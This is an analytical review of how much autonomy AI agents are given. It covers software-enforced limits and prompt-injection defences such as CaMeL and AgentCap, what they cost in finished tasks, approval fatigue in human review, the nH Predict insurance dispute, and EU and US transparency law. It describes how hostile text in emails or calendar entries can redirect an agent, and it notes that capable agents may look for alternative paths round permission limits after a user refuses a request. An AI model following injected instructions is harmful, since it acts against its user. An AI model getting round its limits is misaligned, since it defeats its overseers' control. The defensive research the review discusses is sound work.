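Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that ExxonMobil runs one level below their ability. The first, a data-engineering agent, can find a gap in drilling data, diagnose the cause and start a repair job, but a person approves consequential repairs because a bad one can corrupt other data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company lets it only give advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is in the well. Both systems are in use, so they are better evidence than a proposed design that a company can keep an agent below its ability. Zheng and colleagues give no figures for what the company loses by limiting them.

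Autonomy is also separate from other qualities people mean by "advanced". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates agents separately on autonomy, efficacy, the complexity of their goals and the generality of their skills.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* adds a five-level scale for what an agent can access and change. At the lowest level, the model only works on text that someone gives it. The next levels add safe local tools, then read-only access to outside sources, then changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts. The top level adds changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

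On this account, whether an action can be reversed depends on the action, not on who approves it. A manager's approval may catch a mistaken payment before it is sent, but it doesn't make the payment easier to recover afterward. Designers can make an action reversible by having the agent write to a draft record, which becomes final only in a separate step.

An agent with limited tools and permissions can therefore safely have more autonomy. One that reads new legislation and posts summaries on an internal page can run unattended, but one that files contracts probably shouldn't. In the paper's example from practice, an agent in a public office sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. In one version of the design, an expert confirmed every email. As the sorting became more accurate, the designers dropped that step, and the agent now asks for confirmation only when its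 confidence is low. The designers class the emails as reversible because the recipient can correct a mistake. That is reasonable for a misdirected receipt, but correcting the mistake doesn't undo the disclosure of personal data.

### Ways to limit an agent

Suppose a company wants a model to handle its suppliers' invoices. The strictest limit is to give the model no tools, so an employee pastes in each invoice and gets back a draft payment to enter by hand. With read-only tools, the agent can look up the original order and point out a mismatch but can't pay the invoice. In a fixed workflow, the model only extracts the supplier and the amount, and ordinary software compares them with the order.

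A looser limit is an approval step, where the agent prepares the payment and waits for a person to approve it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and products, shows how much these steps vary. Some cover a single action, and others cover a whole plan or a wider set of permissions. Some appear only when the agent's confidence is low, and some let the user send a plan back with comments.

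Finally, the company can let the agent pay by itself but have the payment software refuse payments to any supplier who isn't on an approved list. This works whatever the model writes, as long as the list is correct and the agent has no other way to pay.

Most experiments that limit an agent's tools and permissions come from research on prompt injection, in which an agent reads a web page or an email and follows instructions hidden there as if they came from its user. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the rule that text an agent reads from an untrusted source must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so their designs give up some generality.

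In the simplest design, the model picks an action from a fixed menu and never sees the result. A customer-service agent might choose between a link to the last order and a link to the password settings. Another design makes the agent commit to a plan before it reads any outside data. If the user says "send today's schedule to my boss", the agent plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A hostile calendar entry could change the email's contents, but it couldn't add a step or a recipient.

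A third design uses two models. One plans and uses tools but never sees outside text, and the other reads outside text but has no tools. The first model can still pass on an email address that the second found, without seeing the address itself.

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) is a thorough version of the two-model design. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The planning model writes a complete Python program from the user's request and a description of the tools. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. It can check a policy before every tool use, for example one that forbids emailing private data to anyone who lacks permission to read it.

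### The price in finished tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four specialised ones. Across five models, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the drop was 13.4 points.

The experiments ran with CaMeL's security policies switched off, so the loss comes from the design itself, mainly from fixing the plan in advance. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected in a file, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches already in its program. In several runs, one agent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby period, and the program carried on. Stronger models probably lost less because they write programs that allow for more possibilities.

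Turning the policies on reduces task completion further. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL then completed only 18 of 48 tasks, while the paper's own agent completed roughly twice as many under rules that were always active. Some of CaMeL's failures were unavoidable, because the tasks required following instructions in a file from an untrusted source, and the rule was that such files must never determine the agent's actions. An agent can complete these tasks only if someone relaxes the rule or vouches for the file. The paper's agent completed them by letting a person vouch for the file. A better model won't remove the need for a person in such tasks, because that need comes from the rule.

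*AgentSys* (2026) tested CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. CaMeL completed about 30% of harmless tasks, less than half the unrestricted agent's rate. The paper's own design also isolates outside text, but it completed slightly more tasks than the unrestricted agent, apparently because a shorter working memory helped the main agent keep to the request.

The crudest limits on an agent's tools can reduce task completion the most. AgentDojo, a widely used set of 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel and office work, includes a "tool filter" that has the model list the tools it will need before it starts, then disables the rest. In *The Same Zero* (2026), an agent based on DeepSeek-chat completed 86.6% of banking runs without the filter and 25.0% with it. With the paper's own defence, the rate was 79.7%. All of these runs contained hostile text, which can itself derail a task, so the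 results don't measure how much the limits reduce completion on harmless work.

In *AgentCap*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) tested permissions that ordinary software enforces outside the model. Before each use of a tool, the agent must get a short-lived permit for that action. Under their banking rules, the agent can get a permit to send money only after checking the balance. The permit is valid for one payment within 30 seconds, and the recipient must come from a trusted source, such as the user's request. The software refuses the payment if the account number appears only in a document the agent has read.

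| Limit | Model | Tasks | Change in completed tasks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool filter | DeepSeek-chat | AgentDojo banking | −61.6 |
| CaMeL without policies | Average of five models | Delegated professional tasks | −21.6 |
| CaMeL without policies | Average of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 | Delegated professional tasks | −13.4 |
| Progent | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | −13.4 |
| AgentCap | GPT-5.4 | AgentDojo | −7.2 |
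| AgentCap | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | −3.1 |

The rows differ in models and tasks, so they don't rank the designs exactly. AgentCap's loss of 3.1 points amounts to three tasks out of 97 in a single run, which could easily be chance. On a second benchmark with 51 harmless tasks, AgentCap lost 11.7 points with GPT-4o and 5.9 with GPT-5.4.

AgentCap also had an advantage few offices would have. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao read descriptions of the tasks before writing the rules, though they froze the rules before the tests. In Progent, an earlier system, the model writes the rules for each task as it arrives. Those rules often blocked legitimate actions that the model hadn't foreseen, which probably explains much of the larger loss. Checking a permit takes less than a fifth of a millisecond, so the delay is negligible, but the results don't include the time people spend writing rules. Rules can also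 contradict each other. A program that checks AgentCap's policies found that one set, for customer service, made it impossible to delete a customer.

### The price in human attention

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the reported losses of up to 30% for designs like CaMeL are misleading. The usual comparison is between a restricted agent that works alone and an unrestricted one that never has to ask for approval. But real products often make an unrestricted agent request approval for consequential actions, and the usual scores leave out the work this involves.

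The team, mostly at Microsoft, therefore counted approvals on AgentDojo. Their basic agent needs approval for every consequential action. The other agents track which data came from untrusted sources, and need approval only when an action would break a rule about such data. Fides, an earlier design, also hides untrusted text from the planning model until the model requests it. The team's new agent, Prudentia, adds a description of the rules to the model's instructions, so the model can take them into account when planning. The table gives the results for the model o3-mini.

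| Agent | Tasks finished without any approval | Approvals over all finished tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic with data tracking | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| Fides | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Software-enforced limits can therefore increase an agent's autonomy, in the sense of its ability to work without a person. They restrict what the agent may do, but they also give people fewer reasons to interrupt it. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as Fides (19.2 against 36.8) but finished slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

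Prudentia requires fewer decisions from the user partly because the user can vouch for a whole email instead of approving each job in it separately. If an email lists ten jobs, the user makes one decision instead of ten, but a careless click then authorises all ten.

Kolluri and colleagues assume that people always approve the right actions and stop the wrong ones. They also point out that rules about data can replace human review only as a defence against attacks. An agent that misunderstands a request may still follow all of these rules.

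Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software jobs supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to allow or refuse every action. For the second group, a model selected which actions needed approval. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

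| Who decides | Average number of prompts | Total time (seconds) | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 142 | 59.6% |
| A model, which asks about some actions | 10.0 | 120 | 53.9% |
| The user's standing rules | 10.9 | 129 | 39.6% |

Most necessary actions went through in all three groups. People who reviewed every action spent about eight seconds on each and still allowed two in five of the actions nobody had requested. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 saved only 22 seconds, because people spent longer on each remaining prompt.

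The standing rules did worst because people rarely used them to decide anything. People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the software then asked about unrequested actions, they approved two-thirds of them. Setting rules may have made people feel that the checking was already done, but the study can't show this. Yan also added participants to the third group after random assignment had ended.

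Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68% of the unrequested actions. The experiment was also a simulation, and people may be more careful with their own money and messages.

### When approval becomes a formality

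A level 4 agent whose user always clicks "yes" is in effect a level 5 agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes this point about banks and insurers, and suggests how to detect automatic approval. A firm can record how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It can also plant proposals with a serious mistake, block them before they take effect, and count how many the reviewers catch.

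Human approval probably often becomes a weaker safeguard as people keep using an agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. An agent that learns from past approvals may therefore treat approvals given out of fatigue as evidence of trust. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell AI products, have named approval fatigue as a core weakness.

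People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), however, often chose to check less when little was at stake, though at other times they stopped paying attention without noticing. Interviews are weak evidence about lapses that people don't notice. Yan's study took people about 11 minutes on average, including the questionnaires, which is too short to show what happens after months of prompts.

Even an attentive reviewer may lack the information to decide whether to approve an agent's action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of problem reports about agents and files, gives the example of a request to run a file named setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that judging an action may require information that the action itself doesn't contain. Sending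 a spreadsheet to a colleague may be harmless unless the agent copied salary data into it three steps earlier.

Microsoft has argued for sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to reviewers. This should let people give each decision more attention, but it requires a way to identify those actions. In Yan's study, a model sent all seven unrequested actions to reviewers, who still approved them 46% of the time.

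### Limits on stronger models

Limits may reduce agents' task performance less as models improve. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, the strongest models generally lost the fewest tasks, although AgentCap's loss on AgentDojo was larger with the newer GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4o. Companies will still have a commercial reason to loosen limits, but a smaller loss makes keeping them easier to justify.

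It is much less clear whether the limits will hold as models improve. Persuasion doesn't work on software that blocks a payment, however capable the model is. But AgentCap's guarantee assumes that the agent can act only through the tools the software checks, and a more capable agent may be better at finding gaps in the rules. For example, forbidding an agent to use its delete tool achieves little if it is also allowed to run any program it writes. *Let the Agent Do It?* observes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a user denies a request, and that they can exceed the scope of a task without violating any permission. The benchmark experiments mostly tested whether hostile text could misdirect a model, not whether a very capable model trying to finish its task could get around the limits.

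## What deployed systems show

Engineers have built servers that give repeatable output and models whose workings people can read, but few of the AI products people use have either. Their rarity is weak evidence about what is possible, because companies ship what sells and copy one another. Many products also run on the same few models, so thirty products may represent only a handful of independent attempts. A product that lacks one of these properties is more informative, because it can show that the property isn't essential.

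### How an insurer used nH Predict

One well-documented dispute about opacity concerns nH Predict, the care-prediction tool that Cofone wrote about. Its maker, naviHealth, manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans. These are private alternatives to Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. A subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in May 2020.

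Patients and the families of patients who have died are suing the company. According to their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million earlier patients, then predicts how long the patient will need care. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient who entered a skilled nursing facility on 3 June 2019. The tool projected 16.6 days of care, and according to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth stopped coverage on the 17th day.

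The two sides disagree about who made such decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool that helps patients and staff plan care. According to the company, a care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, may approve care but not deny it, and a physician reviews every case that might end in a denial.

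The patients allege that the software made the decisions in practice, because managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the forecast and disciplined or dismissed those who didn't. The news outlet STAT reported the 1% target in an investigation that cited internal documents. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the company has said that it uses the tool only as a guide. One percent of a 16.6-day forecast is about four hours, so if the target applied to each patient and not to an average, it left staff almost no room for judgement, whatever their formal authority.

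### The rise in denials

Senate staff obtained UnitedHealthcare's figures for prior authorization, in which the insurer decides whether to cover care before it begins.

| Requests for | Denied in 2019 | Denied in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All post-acute care | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

(The report gives the increase for post-acute care as 172%, but these figures make it 161%.)

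The figures don't show that nH Predict caused the increase. They count refusals to admit patients to a facility, while the lawsuit is largely about ending stays early. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate staff that the tool didn't decide admissions. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 describes coordinators using it to determine the best placement for a patient, but the company says any suggestion that it decided admissions is an error.

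UnitedHealthcare was also testing other kinds of automation in those years. One model led to more denials in early tests, because of evidence that the original reviewers had missed, according to the minutes of an internal committee. It is also unclear when naviHealth's role began. The company says naviHealth started managing some post-acute care for its plans in July 2019, but the Senate staff treat 2022 as the first full year in which it handled requests for skilled nursing facilities. The staff call the data troubling whether software or people made the decisions, and the evidence does not show which did.

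The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare about the subject as recently as July, citing newer reports on post-acute care from the health department's inspector general.

### What the appeal figures can show

The two figures people quote most often about nH Predict are allegations from the lawsuit. The patients allege that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. They make the first claim "upon information and belief", a legal formula for something a party believes but has not yet proved. Their source for the second is a study of insurance plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which are not Medicare Advantage plans, so it doesn't show how often nH Predict patients appealed. Cofone writes that the company knew both figures, but the complaint doesn't establish this.

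Even if both figures were right, they would not support the patients' statement that the tool has a 90% error rate. Out of 100,000 patients denied, 200 would appeal and 180 would win. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800 denials, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 0.2% to nearly 100%. The company could narrow this range by asking independent doctors to review a random sample of denials, without having to explain the model.

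### What the court ordered the company to disclose

The remaining claims in the lawsuit depend on whether people or software made the coverage decisions. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make them, so the company may have broken its contracts if software did. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (9 March 2026) determined which records the patients could see.

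The company had to produce its policies and training materials for skilled nursing claims since January 2017, its projected savings on post-acute care, and performance and pay records for the staff who made recommendations. It also had to produce its AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, and documents on how the tool works, what its developers wanted it to do and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The court refused the patients' request for the tool's underlying data, rules, source code and medical guidelines because it wasn't persuaded that these were relevant to a contract claim.

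UnitedHealth Group had already agreed to produce many of the documents about the tool's development. Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that the company got 30 more days after citing the volume and complexity of the records. The case was still in progress on 4 September, the date of UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

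The patients and the Senate staff had to fight mostly for information about how people used the tool and how often the insurer denied care. Lawyers and clerks can produce that information without any advance in machine learning. Perhaps the most revealing fact in the Senate report, the ninefold rise in denials for skilled nursing facilities, comes from counting decisions. Regulators couldn't see the rise because insurers reported only an overall denial rate, which had barely changed. The Senate staff therefore recommended that Medicare collect denial figures separately for each type of care.

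The case shows that a system can be opaque to patients and regulators for reasons unrelated to its complexity, as Burrell's distinction between secrecy and complexity suggests. It doesn't test whether anyone could understand the model, since the patients didn't get the code.

### Who benefits from secrecy

Cofone and the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg argue that the people who choose opacity often benefit from it. They treat opacity as a principal-agent problem, the risk that someone acting for others will serve their own interests instead. If an insurer relies on a forecast that underestimates how long a patient will need care, the insurer saves money and the patient bears the cost. The insurer also controls what the patient can find out about the forecast. The patients allege that staff refused requests for nH Predict reports, saying the information was proprietary.

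Companies often keep a system's criteria secret on the grounds that people would otherwise game it. Cofone argues that this is a risk only when people can easily change what the system measures without really improving their position. Patients can't change their age to get a longer survival forecast, and a borrower who builds up a record of paying on time really is a better risk. Companies also commonly cite trade secrecy, which may be a good reason to protect source code but is a poor one for hiding an error rate. Cofone recommends different disclosures for different audiences. The public could see summaries of performance, regulators could see detailed validation studies, and independent auditors could examine the code under confidentiality agreements.

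He goes further than the court record in two places. He says the company resisted disclosure because it would have revealed what the system was doing, but the company's stated reasons were that the requests were irrelevant or too burdensome, and the court accepted some of these objections. He also presents the order as a model of disclosure matched to the needs of oversight, but the court excluded the source code because it was irrelevant to a contract claim, and it might well be needed in another lawsuit. His main argument still holds, because the company could have published its denial rates by type of care at any time.

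Companies that sell AI agents also differ widely in what they disclose. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 30 agents, including eight items per agent on safety and testing. They found nothing for 135 of these 240 items. They found all eight for Anthropic's Claude Code but only one each for the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI. Since one company published all eight, the gaps for other agents are not inherent to AI agents.

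### What providers promise about repeatable answers

The largest providers have never promised identical answers to the same request through their ordinary programming interfaces, which other companies' software uses to access their models. OpenAI added a seed setting in November 2023 and said it would make answers consistent most of the time. Each answer came with a code identifying the server's configuration, so developers could tell when a change on OpenAI's side might have altered the results. The table compares three providers' documentation at the end of 2025.

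| Provider | Seed | Temperature | Identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In the older interface, but not in the one launched in March 2025 | Fixed when a model reasons before answering | Best effort with a seed |
| Google | Yes | Adjustable, but Google advised leaving it at 1 for Gemini 3 | Best effort with a seed |
| Anthropic | No | Adjustable, except when a model reasons at length before answering | Not guaranteed, even at temperature 0 |

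Customers have lost some control over randomness since 2023. OpenAI fixed the temperature of its first reasoning models, released in September 2024, and launched its newer interface without a seed setting. Google kept the temperature setting for Gemini 3 but warned that values below 1 could cause loops or worse answers. This is consistent with what Pipis and colleagues found in open reasoning models.

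From September 2025, Thinking Machines and other teams were making repeatable output practical, so variation was becoming easier to avoid even as these products moved in the opposite direction. The products' fixed temperatures did not prevent repeatability, since seeded sampling can be repeatable at any temperature. Providers may have judged that too few customers wanted repeatable answers to justify slower or more complicated servers. Customers who did want them could run an open model on a deterministic server.

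### How much autonomy companies build in

Staufer and colleagues also rated their 30 agents on the five-level scale, which runs from level 1, where the user is an operator, to level 5, where the user is an observer. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3, and agents that operate a web browser were at levels 4 and 5. Products for building business agents had a split rating, because people make most of the choices while designing an agent, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5.

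| Product | Level | When a person approves actions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | 2 to 4 | Before sensitive steps, such as paying at a checkout |
| Perplexity's Comet | 4 to 5 | Not once the task has started |
| HubSpot's Breeze, after setup | Up to 5 | By default, but agents that start automatically can run without approval |

Nearly all the agents depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Breeze supports only OpenAI's models, so one company's models can power both a product that stops at a checkout and one that runs unattended. Model family alone therefore can't explain the differences in autonomy, though the products may use different versions of a model.

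Some of the differences would probably take little work to remove. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the agents, but none for four others that run on their own. If those four really have no stop control, that is incidental to how they are currently built, since their jobs don't require them to be unstoppable.

The Index can't show how common autonomy is among AI products, because it included only fairly autonomous agents. Each one had to do most of its work independently, choose its own tools and be able to make changes on a computer. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and did not test the agents, so the agents may have controls that the documents don't mention. They asked the companies for corrections, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

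The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, a summary on the project's website, adds that autonomy levels are rising. But the agents in the Index represent the market on a single date, 31 December 2025. The previous edition used different criteria for choosing agents, and only nine of its categories of information carried over unchanged, so comparing the two editions is a poor way to measure a rise.

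### What users allow an agent to do

Records of use are better evidence of how much autonomy people actually grant. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on whole sessions of Claude Code, an agent used mostly for programming. It also draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that other companies built on Claude. These calls cover many more kinds of work, but Anthropic could examine each one only in isolation.

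The researchers measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch of work in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. This growth therefore reflects the most ambitious uses rather than typical ones. Time is also an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model can do the same unsupervised work in fewer minutes.

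Users supervised the agent differently as they gained experience.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approvals | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Stretches of work that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Claude Code asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the settings. Experienced users turned this off more often, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that these users were still paying attention. That is plausible, but they may also have interrupted more because they gave the agent harder tasks. The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

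In the sample of tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible. The agents were probably supervised less closely than these figures suggest. Claude classified the calls, and when the researchers checked its work, they found that it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. But customers may have had people review the results later, where Anthropic couldn't see it. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests rather than real work. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where mistakes are comparatively easy to find, so the results may not apply to medicine or law.

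A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions by the agent overall, about eight when people kept most of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when they left most of the planning to Claude. An agent can therefore have a lot of freedom in how it carries out a task but little in choosing the task, so a single level of autonomy doesn't describe both.

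The second study leaves out sessions in which Claude Code ran without a person, although Anthropic says they are a substantial share of use. Its averages therefore describe supervised work and miss some of the most autonomous uses. Both studies predate the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Whether the models changed or the users did

Longer unsupervised work could mean that models became more capable, that people gave them more freedom, or both. Anthropic points out that the longest stretches grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, which suggests that capability wasn't the only cause. This is weak evidence, since people may take weeks to discover what a new model can do. The product was also changing daily, and the number of users was growing quickly.

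Newer and experienced users may differ in more than experience, so comparing them may be less direct evidence that people grant agents more freedom over time than it seems. The comparison includes only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have trusted it more from the start. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time to find out whether trust grows.

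The second study comes closer to separating the user's effect from the model's. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. The agent took about 12 actions per prompt for experts and five for novices, or 2.4 times as many. After the researchers adjusted for the model family, the month, the user's occupation and the type and value of the work, each step up the scale was still associated with 9% more actions, which compounds to about 41% over four steps. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from those factors, but some of it remains among people using the same family of models. The ratings depended partly on how precisely people worded their instructions, so the remaining gap may reflect clearer prompts as much as greater trust.

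Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Interventions may have fallen because a better model needed less correction, because staff had more reason to let it work uninterrupted, or both.

Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product jointly determine how much autonomy an agent has in practice. The evidence supports this, though it doesn't show how much each contributes. Better models probably made long unsupervised work more useful, but a user can easily turn approvals on or off without any change to the model. An experiment could separate the causes by randomly giving similar users an older or a newer model with the same default settings, then recording which actions they let it take without asking.

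## How laws, policy papers and public opinion treat these properties

If the model, the user and the product together determine how much an agent does unsupervised, a law that calls AI "autonomous" could be referring to any of them. A legislator who believes that opacity is unavoidable, and that nobody can explain an AI system's decisions, can either keep such systems away from important decisions or give up on explanations, while one who believes that the builder chose an opaque design can demand explanations and leave the builder to find a system that provides them.

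### Autonomy in the EU's definition of AI

The European Union's AI Act applies to machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) tre,at autonomy as a necessary condition but require very little of it. A system meets this condition if it can produce an output that no person controlled by hand or specified exactly, even if a person has to supply every input. The condition excludes only systems that work entirely under manual control. A spam filter that labels one message at a time and never deletes anything meets it.

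In this sense autonomy is essential to AI, but only by definition, which doesn't mean AI systems must act without supervision. Under the guidelines, a system's maker should consider its level of autonomy when planning human oversight.

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system doesn't mention opacity or randomness. It says a system "may" show adaptiveness, the ability to go on learning during use, but doesn't require it. The European Commission's guidelines on the definition count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI. These programs draw conclusions from knowledge that doctors have written down, so they can give the same answer every time and show which rules they applied. A system can therefore be AI under the Act without being random or opaque. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the Act.

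Wording like this spreads because legislators borrow definitions from one another. Sun and colleagues traced most definitions in laws and standards to a few sources, mainly a standard textbook and the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. They also mention an earlier comparison, which found that researchers defining AI stressed what the systems do technically, while policymakers compared them with human thinking and behaviour.

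### What the Act requires, and when

The European Commission's public case for the AI Act begins with opacity. Its website summary, *AI Act*, states that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so it can be hard to tell whether a job applicant or benefit claimant was treated unfairly. The word "often" makes this an observation about present systems, and the summary does not specify whether the cause is secrecy, lack of expertise or the model itself.

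The Act contains several duties that people call transparency duties, and they start on different dates. The dates in the table come from the European Commission and from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

| Date | Duty that begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content |
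| 2 December 2026 | Add such marks to the output of certain generative systems that were on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Transparency and human oversight for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Transparency and human oversight for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots |

A company can tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot without understanding the chatbot's weights. The duties for high-risk systems are more demanding, but *Article 13*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, doesn't require a complete explanation either. The maker must design the system with an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency, so that the organisation using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that affect it and, when appropriate,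 how well the system performs for particular groups of people. They need to include information relevant to explaining an output only "where applicable". None of these duties requires a readable model, and most of them resemble the disclosures Cofone wanted from insurers.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overruling their output or stopping them. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting, so the Act treats autonomy here as something that varies. Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of certain decisions made about them using high-risk systems, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could meet most of that duty by explaining its own procedure.

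Oversight may be harder to achieve than transparency. Under Article 14, overseers should stay aware of people's tendency to rely too much on machines, but in Yan's experiment even people who reviewed every action let many unrequested ones through.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The delay is weak evidence that companies can't comply, because one reason for it, according to the European Parliament, was that the technical standards weren't ready. European standards bodies had missed two deadlines, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment is mostly cosmetic, so the EU has only bought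 itself time.

### A lender's duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns down an applicant to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the Act against many lenders, took the position that a lender may not use an algorithm for credit decisions if the algorithm is too opaque for the lender to give accurate and specific reasons.

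The Bureau can easily withdraw guidance of this kind, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. The duty comes from the Act and from Regulation B, the rules that implement it, so it doesn't depend on the circular. Neither the Act nor the regulation makes an exception for complex models.

The law doesn't require lenders to explain a decision at length. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. It also says that lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of employment" can be enough. The impossibility proofs don't rule out a list of reasons like this, because it concerns only one decision.

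The difficult part is accuracy, because the reasons a lender gives must be the ones that determined the decision. The lender can look these up in a readable scoring rule, but usually has to estimate them for a large neural network, and the estimate may be wrong. The law therefore lets the lender choose an opaque model but makes the lender bear the risk of that choice. This makes sense only if opacity is avoidable, which seems to be the case in credit scoring because the data mostly come in tables with meaningful columns.

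### Do some rules ask for the impossible?

Rao argues that some rules on explanation may be mathematically impossible to obey. Rao is right that a given model may have no explanation that is both short enough to meet one limit and accurate enough to meet another, so a law that set both limits too strictly would demand something that doesn't exist. Rao suspects that Article 13, American and Singaporean guidance for banks, and American guidance on medical devices all do this.

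Article 13 requires transparency, which can include test results and a list of known weaknesses. Rao instead reads it as requiring explanations, and cautiously calls its demands "potentially contradictory". That criticism would be fair to a law that demanded "full explainability" in a few sentences for every system, one of Rao's hypothetical examples, but Article 13 demands neither full explainability nor such brevity.

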